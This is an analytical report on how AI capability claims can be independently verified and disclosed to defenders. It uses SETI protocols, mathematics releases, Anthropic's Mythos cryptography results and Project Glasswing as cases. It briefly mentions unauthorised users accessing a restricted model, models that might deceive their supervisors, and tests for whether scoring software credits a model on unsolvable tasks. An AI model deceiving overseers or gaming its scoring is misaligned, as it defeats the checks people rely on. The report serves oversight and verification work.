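John Gertz, a former chairman of the SETI Institute's board, criticises the declaration most broadly in *Post-Detection SETI Protocols & METI* (2016). He argues that no government recognises it as law and that it is too general to settle even who would own an alien probe. He also warns that an excited intern who had never heard of it might announce a detection on social media. Gertz wants national laws, treaties and a standing committee that reports to the UN Security Council.

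Michael Garrett, who chairs the academy's SETI committee, accepts the first point. "We can't enforce anything", he told Cooper and Hanks. He sees the text as guidance for a scientist who has just found something and doesn't know what to do next. The drafters have responded to the charge of vagueness by promising best-practice guidelines and a code of conduct, which are still to come. Shostak doubts that even the guidance is much use, because he thinks any competent astronomer already knows to check a signal. That seems a little harsh. The Russian team checked its own signal but didn't ask anyone else to check it until it was too late, which is the mistake the first principle warns against.

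Duncan Forgan and Alexander Scholz of the University of St Andrews wanted the rules to require more openness. MIT Technology Review's *Too Bad We Didn’t Find Aliens Before the Internet Was Invented* reports that they proposed that researchers publish their criteria for tentative and confirmed detections before they start searching, then release all the data on any candidate as soon as they submit a paper. The academy kept the right to stay quiet while checking. Garrett defends this in *How should we handle alien detection in a world of AI* by saying that the difficulty is making sure that what scientists tell the public is true, though he admits that even small groups struggle to keep such things secret. Forgan and Scholz have the stronger case on criteria, because publishing them early has no downside and would limit the discoverers' freedom to decide what counts as confirmed.

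A discoverer who won't cooperate is a harder problem. Paul Davies, who then chaired the academy's post-detection group, conceded that nothing could stop an astronomer from going straight to the press or to a government. In Centauri Dreams' *SETI* (2010), he replies that a detection would most likely come from within the SETI community, whose members would probably follow the protocol. Garrett now expects it to come instead from someone looking for something else, who may never have read the declaration and so couldn't be counted on to follow it.

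Some SETI researchers also worry about how governments would respond. Gertz had heard from serious American researchers who expected "men in black suits" at the laboratory door as soon as they confirmed a signal, and he doubted that China would share a discovery. Davies, writing several years before Gertz, had found governments completely indifferent to SETI, and Shostak noted that no official even telephoned during the 1997 alarm. But that alarm ended within about a day, and officials might respond differently to a confirmed signal.

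*Geopolitical Implications of a Successful SETI Program* (Wright, Haramia and Swiney, 2022) argues that a state is very unlikely to succeed in monopolising contact, and that the real danger is governments believing in such a monopoly. Secrecy at observatories could feed that belief, so the paper recommends shared data, better protocols and educating policymakers. It was a reply to Wisian and Traphagan, who feared that states would try to monopolise contact and wanted observatories to tighten security in advance. The argument is persuasive for a signal that many telescopes can receive, but it doesn't help a scientist whose government orders silence, and the 2026 declaration itself tells researchers to comply with relevant laws.

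### What AI developers can borrow

An AI developer could adopt the early steps almost unchanged. It could publish its procedure before it has anything to announce, ask a second organisation to check the finding by different methods, and promise to withdraw a claim that fails the checks. It should also have an honest statement ready on the first day of checking, because the 1997 team had only half a day before a reporter called. A developer can repeat a result more easily than an astronomer can. Sheikh's team never detected BLC-1 again, but a developer can usually run the same model on the same task again, and can let outsiders do so. As a further check, based on the lookalikes, it could give the model a task that has no solution and see whether the scoring software still records a success.

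The rules on timing carry over less well to AI. Astronomers lose little by saying nothing for a year while they check a signal from another star, because nobody is in danger. But if a model can break into hospital computers, the hospitals are exposed while the developer checks the finding, particularly if a rival has a similar model. The 1989 text is a better guide here than its successors, because under it discoverers were to tell national authorities before the public. A developer also has far more money at stake than an astronomer, so it is risky to let the developer judge when a finding is certain enough to report. Even the no-reply rule, whose nearest equivalent would be a pause in further development, depends on everyone who is able to act waiting.

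The protocol is least helpful on how to handle dangerous details. Publishing a confirmed signal would normally harm nobody, so the drafters ask for everything to be published, including any message in the signal. An AI developer that followed this literally after its model wrote working attack code would release the code along with the news. Gertz is unusual among SETI writers in considering this problem. He imagined a message containing the recipe for a self-replicating toxin, and proposed that a committee divide up the data so that linguists would see the message but only a few astronomers would know the coordinates of its source. He conceded that the coordinates would be hard to hide, because many telescopes have to observe a signal to confirm it. Confirming an AI capability while protecting dangerous details is easier, because outside testers can run the model on the developer's computers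 without learning how to build another one.

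## Checking an AI capability claim: methods, costs and who is independent

Outsiders can check some AI claims in an afternoon, while others take months and still leave room for argument, depending mostly on the kind of claim. A developer might announce a proof, a working attack, a test score, an improvement in what people can do with the model's help, or a faster pace of AI research, listed here roughly from easiest to hardest to check. Besides confirming that a result is correct, a checker has to find out whether the model produced it without human help and how often it could do something similar.

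### What a check can establish

A mathematical proof is the best case because a computer can check it. A person or, often, another model rewrites the proof in Lean, a programming language for mathematics, and a small program confirms that every step follows from earlier ones. If the proof passes, the theorem as written in Lean is true, even if nobody understands the argument. This kind of checking matters more now that many AI proofs are too big for humans to digest (The Economist, *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results*, 2026).

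The theorem written in Lean may not be the one mathematicians care about, though. *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that people still have to read the formal statement, because a slightly wrong definition can turn a famous problem into an easy one. Sometimes this is quick. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) describes an OpenAI model's proof about the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros govern how the prime numbers are spaced. The model proved that no zero has a real part above 7/8. The formal statement is nine lines long and takes its definition of the function from Lean's shared library, which leaves little room for a mistake. A theorem that needed fifty new definitions would take an expert far longer to read.

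An attack on a cipher or a computer system can be almost as convincing if it runs from start to finish. The checker can pick a new secret key, hide it from the attacking program and see whether the program recovers it, without having to understand why the attack works. But success on one target may not carry over to another. A method that breaks a short key may fail against a long one, and an attack on a test network may rely on a weakness that real networks don't have.

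Benchmark scores are easy to reproduce but hard to interpret. The model may have seen the answers in training, as OpenAI feared with Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench, so a checker needs questions the developer has never seen. The score also depends on how many attempts the model gets, how much computing power it can use and which tools it has.

The best-known failure to arrange an independent check involved FrontierMath, a set of very hard, unpublished mathematics problems that the research group Epoch AI introduced in November 2024. The best models at the time solved under 2% of them. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25%. OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had access to most of the problems and solutions. Epoch first acknowledged OpenAI's support that same day, in a revised version of its paper, and many of the mathematicians who had written problems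 learned of it only in January. Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch said that its contract had barred it from disclosing OpenAI's involvement until around the launch of o3, and admitted that Epoch should have been more open with its contributors. OpenAI had agreed not to train on the problems, but only verbally.

The version of o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it. This doesn't show that OpenAI had cheated, because the released model was different from the one it announced, OpenAI had probably used more computing power in its own test, and Epoch had updated the problem set. But in December, outsiders had no good way to rule out cheating. A set of problems OpenAI had never seen would probably have settled the question within days.

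Some claims are about what people can do with a model, such as that engineers work twice as fast with it or that a novice can use it to plan a biological attack. Checking these takes a randomized trial that compares people working with and without the model. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, ran one in 2025 with 16 experienced programmers and 246 tasks from software projects they knew well. The programmers took 19% longer with AI tools, but thought afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. The tools and the 19% figure are long out of date, but the gap between the programmers' estimate and the measured result is still a good reason not to rely on an AI developer's survey of its own staff.

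Trials like this get harder to run as the tools improve. When METR tried to repeat the study with newer tools, some programmers didn't want to do tasks without AI, which skewed the sample. In trials of weapons skills, the organisers can't let participants make a weapon, so they grade written plans or harmless laboratory work instead.

Claims that AI is speeding up AI research are the hardest to check, although the developers' highest thresholds for automated research depend on them. A developer can't compare its progress with that of an identical company working without AI. A speed-up on one task is also a poor measure of the speed-up in a whole project. Suppose writing code takes 40 of the 100 days in a research project, and a model makes it ten times faster. The project now takes 60 + 4 = 64 days, so it goes about 1.6 times as fast. Even if the coding took no time, the project would go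 only 100/60, or about 1.7 times, as fast, which is less than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold.

To check such a claim properly, an outsider would need the company's records of experiments, computing use and staff time. They would then have to separate the effect of AI from that of buying more chips and hiring more people. A cheaper partial check would be to give the model a research question whose answer the company's staff have found but not published, and compare its answer with theirs.

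### What it cost to check two attacks

*Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (Anthropic, 2026) announced two cryptography results on 28 July 2026. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found both, and each cost roughly $100,000 in model use. One was easy to check because the attack can be run, while the other took far more work to check.

The first attack was on HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. HAWK was a candidate in a competition run by NIST, the US standards agency. Mythos found a symmetry in its mathematical structure that makes keys easier to recover. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the attack cut the expected work from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Finding, developing and verifying the attack took about 60 hours.

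According to The Hacker News, the released program takes a public key, recovers an equivalent secret key in an expected three hours and 42 minutes on a 96-core server, and signs a message with that key. NIST's reference software then accepts or rejects the signature, which shows whether the program worked.

That settles the matter for HAWK-256, which is only a practice target. The designers intended two larger versions for real use. Anthropic estimates that the attack reduces the work needed to break them from 2¹⁵⁰ to 2¹⁰⁸ operations for one and from 2²⁸⁸ to 2¹⁸² for the other. Both still require far too many operations for anyone to check the estimates by running the attack.

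The second result concerned AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. The version in question scrambles data in ten rounds, and researchers study weakened versions with fewer rounds to gauge its safety margin. Mythos made the best attack of its kind on seven rounds 200 to 800 times faster, by Anthropic's estimate. But the attacker would still need about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages encrypted under one key, so nobody can run the attack in full. Anthropic ran a complete attack on a toy cipher with a 24-bit key, measured parts of the real attack using separate programs in three languages, and projected the total from those results.

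Mythos found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers then needed nearly a month to become confident that it was correct. They were not cryptographers, and they spent several hundred hours preparing the paper and learning enough of the field to check the result. A company can buy more computing much faster than it can find people able to check such work, and Anthropic expects human researchers to become the bottleneck as models produce more results. The Hacker News calls the human effort the higher cost, though in money that isn't obvious, since a few hundred hours of a researcher's time may well cost less than $100,000.

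Anthropic also had an attack on a shortened version of LEA, a cipher for small devices. Although it had found this attack more recently, Anthropic was much more confident in it because it could pick a random key and watch the attack recover that key. Developers could save a lot of checking by asking their models for a runnable version of each result, even if it only runs on a toy target.

Anthropic consulted academics about the validity of its findings and sent advance copies to US government and industry partners. It told the HAWK team in June, four to eight weeks before publication, and the team helped to verify the attack. Anthropic did not specify in its announcement to the NIST forum whether the team had checked the mathematics, run the program or done both. On 29 July The Hacker News looked for an independent reproduction and found none. Later that day the HAWK team confirmed the central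 finding and withdrew the scheme, because the available fixes would have made it uncompetitive. The team's confirmation is better evidence than an endorsement from a friendly professor, because the designers had every reason to look for a mistake, but nobody had a comparable stake in seven-round AES.

The withdrawal confirmed that the attack worked, but not how large an advance in AI capability it represented. According to Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, Daan van Gent, whose earlier work opened the route to the attack, believes only one modest step was missing. Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, said the harder part is finding the right direction. A human reached similar results later the same week. Mythos succeeded where experts had failed for two years, but it was not far ahead of them.

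Anthropic was fairly open about human help. The person working with Mythos on HAWK had a background in theoretical computer science and mostly advised on managing the project. On AES, the model at first responded that no improvement was possible. Anthropic published the messages that redirected it, typos included. They contain no cryptography and tell the model to aim higher and not to switch to an easier target. Readers can judge from these details whether the model worked almost autonomously.

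Anthropic and its academic partners built a benchmark of 191 tasks to help measure how often a model could repeat this result. Five models each broke between 65% and 86% of the easier schemes and between six and 12 of the full-strength schemes in the harder group.

### Announcing mathematics before October 2026

A literature search would have prevented a claim that OpenAI withdrew in October 2025. Kevin Weil, who led its science work, posted that GPT-5 had solved ten open problems of the mathematician Paul Erdős and made progress on eleven more. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that tracks these problems, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". The site listed a problem as open if Bloom did not know of a solution, and GPT-5 had found solutions that other people had already published. Weil deleted the post. Finding the solutions was useful, and they may all have been correct, but nobody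 had checked that they were new. A Lean check would not have caught the error, because it tests only whether a proof is correct.

The dispute over the International Mathematical Olympiad that July was about timing and who marked the work. An experimental OpenAI model and a version of Google DeepMind's Gemini each solved five of the six problems in this contest for school students, enough for a gold medal. Three former medallists marked OpenAI's answers for the company, while the Olympiad's own coordinators marked Google's. OpenAI announced its score on 19 July, the day of the closing ceremony, and Google followed two days later. Joseph Myers, one of the coordinators, said the organisers had wanted companies to wait a week so that attention stayed on the students. OpenAI's Noam Brown replied that an organiser had asked the company only to wait until after the ceremony, which it did.

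Both accounts could be true if the organisers did not give every company the same written request. A statement by Gregor Dolinar, the Olympiad's president, is more instructive. He said the organisers could confirm that proofs were correct, but not how much computing the companies had used, whether people had helped, or whether anyone could reproduce the results.

Mathematicians made sharper complaints in 2026. In August some of them accused OpenAI of research misconduct over ten AI-generated results (Howlett, *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*). OpenAI's model then solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a million-dollar question about the equations of fluid flow. The Lean check took 17 hours, according to Thakker's *Lean 4 Formal Proofs* (2026). But two mathematicians, Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, had been working on the same problem, and OpenAI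 appeared to have pre-empted them. Twenty-four winners of the Fields Medal, the best-known prize in mathematics, signed a letter of objection (Hindustan Times, *Top mathematicians are outraged by OpenAI’s methods*, 2026).

On 21 September, OpenAI announced in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence* that the same model had resolved more than 100 long-standing open problems, but it gave no details of most of them. OpenAI had approached several mathematicians about joining an external advisory board, but they had instead formed an independent nine-member group, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI).

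Eight days later the group published AGMAI's *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), drawing on more than 600 replies to a survey of mathematicians. It began by asking companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outsiders can't use. For companies that carry on regardless, it recommends that they:

- publish the model's name, the prompts, a summary of its reasoning, the time taken and the estimated cost
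- formalise proofs as far as possible, and state clearly what they have not formalised
- explain how they chose the problems, and how many of similar difficulty the model failed to solve
- put the results in a repository that no AI company controls
- refrain from using the results as marketing

The group also asks companies to fund efforts to understand the proofs and to let existing non-profit institutions decide how to spend the money. Nearly all of its requests, apart from this one and the rule on marketing, would also suit other capability claims. The figure for failures is especially useful, because a list of successes can't show whether a model solves half the problems it tries or one in a thousand.

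### The October releases

OpenAI drew on this advice for a much larger release on 6 October. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* describes the release, which covered 372 open problems. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI counted 63% of these as fully solved and another 27% as solved in special cases. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, so it fully solved roughly 6% of those it tried. OpenAI had given a rate of 45% in an earlier announcement. The two rates may well refer to different sets of problems, but they show how much an announced rate can depend on the denominator.

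By 10 October, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but Leech and colleagues noted that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for work at the frontier of mathematics. Some results also depended on others in the same release, so an error in one paper could invalidate several. For example, a 62-page proof about equations with fractional solutions relied on two new results that nobody outside OpenAI had yet confirmed.

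OpenAI followed only some of AGMAI's recommendations. It published compute estimates (an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result) and the number of problems attempted, but gave prompts and reasoning summaries for only ten results. It put the papers in its own repository while it looked for a community-hosted one. Сизов (2026) pointed out in *Математичні рішення OpenAI не відповідають галузевим стандартам* that OpenAI had not stopped testing open problems on an unreleased model. AGMAI left it to the mathematical community to judge how well OpenAI had done.

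OpenAI's next, smaller release was a proof of the local smoothing conjecture, a 1991 conjecture about how waves focus. Its models proved the conjecture on 18 October. The Lean version, which allowed a computer to check the proof, was ready the following day, according to 杨 (2026), in *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题*. OpenAI then took about a week to decide how to release the proof, with advice from outside experts, and published it on 26 October.

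OpenAI announced two other results with it. One disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely used assumption about how slow any method of solving certain logic problems must be. The models had a Lean proof for this too. The other was a manuscript on the mathematical foundations of quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that holds atomic nuclei together. It had no Lean proof, and physicists including a Nobel laureate were reviewing it.

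OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* describes these manuscripts as "raw research data". The company asked outside experts to act as "shepherds" and organise groups to understand the results. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi, two of the three people who proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, agreed to lead the work on its refutation together with Ryan Williams of MIT. OpenAI chose them, which in principle makes them less independent, but it's hard to think of better reviewers than the people who had built on the hypothesis for 30 years.

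After the first October release, the AI critic Gary Marcus complained that outsiders knew too little about the model and its procedure to tell whether the ability would extend beyond mathematics (*Brief remark on OpenAI’s giant math drop*, 2026). The Association for Human Mathematics condemned the release, saying that "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done". Aaronson, who quotes this complaint in *The Mathocalypse* (2026), disagrees with it but also wants mathematicians to press the companies to behave better. The New York Times found the field split between excitement and alarm, with worries about peer review and the future of graduate study (*‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’: Mathematics reels after new OpenAI release*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, acknowledged the disruption but said that the work must continue (Landymore, *Sam Altman to Infuriated Mathematicians*,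 2026).

Complaints about credit, students' careers and the culture of mathematics may be entirely fair, but they don't bear on whether the capability exists. By late October, so many proofs had been checked in Lean that its existence was no longer seriously in doubt. Marcus's complaint is relevant to the capability claim because governments and other developers need to know whether the same methods would work on, say, software attacks or AI research. A correct proof doesn't show this, so they would need the procedure or access to the model.

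Thirty-two mathematicians from universities, government and industry met at Harvard that month. Harvard CMSA's *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) recommends that formal proof supplement existing practice and that subject experts guide how people build and maintain the shared libraries. That seems right for capability claims as well, because a computer can check the steps, but an expert has to judge whether the statement is the right one and whether it is new.

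### Who could do the checking

Government institutes are the obvious choice to check a claim about a dangerous capability. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), part of the science ministry, can call on security agencies for knowledge that no university has. Developers have also given both institutes access to models before release. In September 2025 OpenAI reported that CAISI had found two previously unknown weaknesses in ChatGPT agent, which the company then fixed. But this access depends largely on voluntary agreements, and a government that wants to use a capability itself may prefer to keep a finding secret.

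METR is more independent of governments but depends on developers in other ways. It does not take payment from them for its evaluations, though it has accepted free model access and computing credits. It usually decides what to publish, but OpenAI required its own communications and legal staff to approve METR's August 2025 report on GPT-5 because the company had shared sensitive information. METR disclosed this requirement, but readers can't know what the report would have contained without it. Some other evaluators are companies that developers hire, so they have an interest in being hired again.

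Academic panels are expert in their own subjects. Martin Hairer, a Fields medallist on the AGMAI panel, writes in *Why I agreed to join AGMAI* (2026) that members are unpaid and have signed nothing that limits their public statements, beyond the usual confidentiality. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton provides their legal and technical support. However, the group is only advisory and has no power over what OpenAI does. It also has not taken on checking hundreds of proofs, which would be a lot to expect of nine unpaid people with other work.

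Rival developers have the skill, the computing power and a strong motive to find mistakes. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's publicly available models and published their findings. It seems less likely that either would give the other an unreleased model with a dangerous new ability, because the rival would learn what is possible. The rival might also have reason to play the result down.

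The table compares them. The speeds are rough estimates and assume that the checker already has access.

| Verifier | Access to unreleased models | Skill | Speed | Who pays | Freedom to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI and UK AISI | Mostly through voluntary agreements | Strong on cyberattacks and weapons | Days to weeks | Taxpayers | The government decides |
| METR | Agreed case by case | Strong on long software and research tasks | Weeks | Donors, with some free access and computing from developers | Usually its own decision, with at least one exception |
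| Commercial evaluators | Under contract | Varies by firm | Weeks | Often the developer | Depends on the contract |
| Academic panels | Little so far | Best within their own subject | Days for advice, months for a hard result | Universities, or nobody | Wide, apart from confidentiality |
| Rival developers | Little or none | High in most areas | Days | Themselves | Wide, but readers may doubt their motives |

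No single verifier would be enough for a serious jump in capability. If a model learned to break into hospital networks, a government institute could test the attack quickly and keep the details secret, while METR or a similar group tested how reliably the model could carry it out without help. For a new attack on a cipher, cryptographers should be involved from the first week. Involving them that early might have saved Anthropic's two researchers most of their month of work.

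### What "independent" should require

A developer that describes a check as independent should be able to show that the checker was free to reach an unwelcome conclusion and had enough access to do so. An unpaid professor with no conflicts of interest may be unable to check much without running the model, and a contractor with full access may learn a great deal but be unable to publish it.

Financial independence is the easiest kind to arrange. The checker's fee should not depend on the finding, the checker should hold no shares in the developer or a rival, and both sides should disclose any funding before the result comes out. Epoch's contract over FrontierMath did not meet the disclosure condition. The developer should also name the checker before it knows the result, since otherwise it can ask several groups and publish only the most favorable report.

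The checker should have access to the model, with the same tools and computing budget the developer used, and to every human prompt and the record of failed attempts. The checker should also set at least some of the tasks and keep them secret from the developer. Otherwise the checker, like the Olympiad's organisers, can vouch for the answers but not for how the developer got them.

Developers will resist publication of the checker's findings most. They can fairly ask to remove trade secrets and details that would help an attacker, and the checker can agree as long as it discloses in the report that something was removed. The developer should have no veto over the conclusion. The checker also needs to be able to start a check without an invitation, unlike the expert panel that OpenAI and Microsoft agreed on in 2025.

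A developer that waits until it has a result may spend weeks negotiating confidentiality terms for a test that takes three hours on a server, so it should sign the agreements beforehand and rehearse the process on an ordinary model. It should also try to include at least one checker who would prefer the claim to be false, as HAWK's designers surely did.

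## Warning defenders before the public

Outside testers who confirm a dangerous capability usually can't do much about it without defenders, who need a head start on anyone who would use the same news to do harm. People in software security have arranged such head starts for individual flaws for decades. In 2026 Anthropic tried to arrange one for all the flaws a new model could find.

### How coordinated vulnerability disclosure works

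The finder is whoever discovers the flaw, and the vendor is the company or group of volunteers that maintains the software. A coordinator, such as CERT/CC, passes reports between them when they can't manage alone. A typical disclosure goes like this:

1. The finder confirms the flaw and sends the vendor a private report, which lists the affected versions and explains how to reproduce the problem.
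2. The vendor reproduces it, judges how serious it is and tells the finder whether to expect a fix.
3. If the finder can't reach the vendor, or several vendors use the same faulty code, a coordinator contacts everyone who needs to act and helps them agree on a date.
4. The vendor writes and tests the fix while everybody involved keeps quiet.
5. The vendor releases the fix, and the vendor and finder publish a joint advisory. It usually carries a number from a public catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), so that users know which flaw the fix repairs.

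Users still have to install the fix, and attackers can study it to learn where the flaw was.

Security researchers settled on coordinated disclosure after trying two simpler procedures. When finders told only the vendor and set no date for publication, some vendors left flaws unrepaired for years because their customers didn't know to complain. In the 1990s many researchers responded by publishing full details at once, often on the Bugtraq mailing list. This embarrassed vendors into acting, but it also gave attackers instructions before anyone had a fix. Under coordinated disclosure, finders still tell the vendor privately first, but they limit the private period, commonly to 90 days.

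The procedure depends on the flaw being fixable and on a known party being able to fix it. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), a progress report from May, describes a case that met both conditions. An AI model found a flaw in wolfSSL, a security library in billions of devices, that let an attacker forge the certificates websites use to prove their identity, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. wolfSSL's maintainers could repair the code before Anthropic described the flaw in public. CERT/CC had no comparable group to notify about the classifiers that attackers could fool.

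### The 2024 proposal for AI capabilities

In June 2024 a group of AI policy researchers proposed a similar procedure for AI, which they called coordinated disclosure of dual-use capabilities. They used "dual-use" to describe capabilities that could seriously threaten public safety or security but may also help defenders, such as finding software flaws.

The researchers interviewed 66 experts and described four gaps in existing arrangements. Developers and governments lacked reliable tests for dangerous capabilities and didn't agree on which capabilities were dangerous. People who found a dangerous capability had reasons to keep it from the government, such as fear that officials would leak trade secrets. No US office had both the job and the staff to collect reports and pass them on. For some dangers, such as a model that deceives the people supervising it, no agency was clearly responsible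 for responding.

Under the proposal, developers, evaluators working for them, independent researchers and government testers would all report what they found to one coordinator, preferably a US government office. The coordinator would sort the reports and send each to a working group for the kind of danger involved. The health department would lead on biological weapons, for instance, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) on cyberattacks. If hundreds of lives or more were at risk, the report would go to the president and the National Security Council. The researchers estimated that the coordinator would need 15 staff and about $8 million a year to handle between 100 and 1,000 reports.

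A report would identify the developer and the model, give the full results of the dangerous-capability tests, describe current and planned safeguards, and state how much computing power went into training. It would leave out the model's architecture, training data and training methods, because defenders don't need them to prepare and a thief could use them to build a competing system.

In the first of the proposal's two scenarios, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure without help. The developer tells the coordinator, CISA confirms the result, and the developer tightens its security. Government agencies then use the model to find flaws in power grids and other systems so that the owners can fix them. A year later, a hostile state builds a similar model and attacks, with minimal effect.

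In the second scenario, academics test an AI tool for biological design before its release and find that it could help someone design dangerous viruses. The developer or the academics report this, and a working group confirms it in a military laboratory. The developer restricts access to the tool, and companies that make DNA to order improve how they screen orders. The researchers assumed that others could build a similar tool within six to 12 months.

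According to the proposal, defenders in both scenarios have a head start only while attackers either don't know about the capability or can't get a model that has it.

Parts of this system now exist. CAISI and the UK AISI test some models before release. In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that all its member companies had signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and capabilities of concern. At the time of the proposal, it was unclear whether the forum would handle such information at all. The agreement lets one developer warn another, but hospitals and software maintainers aren't parties to it.

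The parts that depend on the US government have made less progress. The reporting duty that the researchers wanted to strengthen came from an executive order, which President Trump revoked in January 2025. California and the European Union now have their own reporting rules. But there still seems to be no US office that takes reports from every kind of finder and passes them to the agencies that can respond, and no standing working group for each danger, so a developer that discovers something alarming mostly has to decide for itself which defenders to warn.

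### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

The public first heard about Claude Mythos by accident. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported that a draft blog post about the model had been left in an unsecured data store that anyone could search. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*, wrote that close to 3,000 files were exposed and that the draft described unprecedented cybersecurity risks. According to Quartz, Anthropic blamed "human error" in setting up an outside publishing tool and closed the store after Fortune contacted the company. Anthropic also confirmed that early customers were testing the model, which it called "a step change".

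Anthropic made its planned announcement 12 days later, on 7 April, in a post also titled *Project Glasswing* (2026). It would give Claude Mythos Preview to organisations that could use it to find and repair flaws in important software, but would not make the model generally available. The launch partners were three cloud providers (Amazon Web Services, Google and Microsoft), four makers of devices, chips and network equipment (Apple, Broadcom, Cisco and NVIDIA), two security firms (CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks), the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in credits for using the model and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. It promised a public report within 90 days and published the May update after 45.

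The April post followed the rules of coordinated disclosure closely. Anthropic said that the model had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, but the post described only flaws that maintainers had already patched. One was a 27-year-old flaw that let an attacker crash any computer running OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security. Another was in a line of code in the video software FFmpeg that automated tests had run five million times without catching the problem. Many partners had already been using the model for several weeks, so some had probably started before the leak.

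Attackers knew from the leak that such a model existed, so the defenders' head start now depended on keeping attackers from using it. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access on the day of the announcement and had used the model regularly since. According to a later Fortune report (2026), they had not used it for cyberattacks. TNW's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model* reported that Anthropic said it was investigating and had found no evidence that its core systems were affected.

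Nobody seems to have come to harm, but the incident shows a risk in Glasswing that ordinary disclosure doesn't have. Somebody with unauthorised access to Mythos could look for new flaws in any software they chose, whereas a leaked flaw report exposes one flaw, which the vendor can hurry to fix. Each additional partner gave outsiders another possible way in.

Anthropic later found a way to help more defenders without giving all of them the model. It first added about 150 organisations in over 15 countries to Glasswing, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group. In August it let business customers scan their own code with a successor, Mythos 5. TNW's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) explains that these customers received a list of flaws with suggested fixes but could not instruct the model directly. Defenders using partners' products would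 also get an alert or a patch, and could not ask the model for an attack.

On 6 October Anthropic merged Glasswing with its programme for verified security professionals, Todd reported in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*. Applicants now choose among three levels of access, and the original Glasswing members moved to the level called Specialized Access. Six months after Glasswing's launch, security teams could apply for access without being on Anthropic's original list of partners, though Anthropic still decided who qualified.

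### How many flaws got fixed

In the May update, Anthropic reported that it and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which runs a large share of the internet's traffic systems, found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in an earlier version with an older Claude model.

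Partners can repair their own products, but open-source projects often depend on a few volunteers. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 of these projects itself. The model estimated that 6,202 of the flaws it found were of high or critical severity. By May, human reviewers had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed that 1,587 were real, but rated only 1,094, or 62.4% of those checked, as that severe. If the same share held for the rest, nearly 3,900 of the 6,202 would be that severe.

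Fixes came much more slowly. The May and November figures below come from Anthropic's dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) quoted it in May, and Anthropic (2026) has since updated it. VulnCheck, a company that sells data on software flaws, recorded the September figures. They cover flaws of every severity, but only in open-source software.

| Date in 2026 | Candidate flaws found | Reported to maintainers | Patched |
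|---|---|---|---|
| 22 May | 23,019 | 1,596 in 281 projects | 97 |
| 8 September | 26,153 | No comparable figure | 421 |
| 2 November | 37,966 | 5,087 in 680 projects | 629 |

By November, maintainers had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them, partly because many of the reports were recent. But even if all 629 patches were for flaws reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 40% of that first batch, more than five months later. Some of the rest were probably duplicates or false alarms, and Anthropic may have missed some patches, since maintainers don't always publish an advisory. Even so, it seems likely that many real flaws went unpatched for well over 90 days.

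The delay comes mostly from a shortage of people. Six outside security firms reproduce the model's findings for Anthropic and write up the real ones, and Anthropic calls this human review the slowest step. By November the firms had confirmed 6,009 findings, but maintainers had received only 1,862 of the findings the firms had handled. Anthropic sent another 3,225 reports without an independent check, some at the maintainers' request. In spring, several maintainers had asked the company to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

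Organisations fixed flaws faster when they could repair their own code. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool to business customers, those customers used a less capable model to patch more than 2,100 flaws. A developer planning a programme like Glasswing could therefore expect its corporate partners to keep up with repairs fairly well, and should budget for people to help open-source volunteers. In August, Anthropic set aside $35 million for open-source security as credits for using its models, which, as TNW pointed out, help projects that already have somebody to use them.

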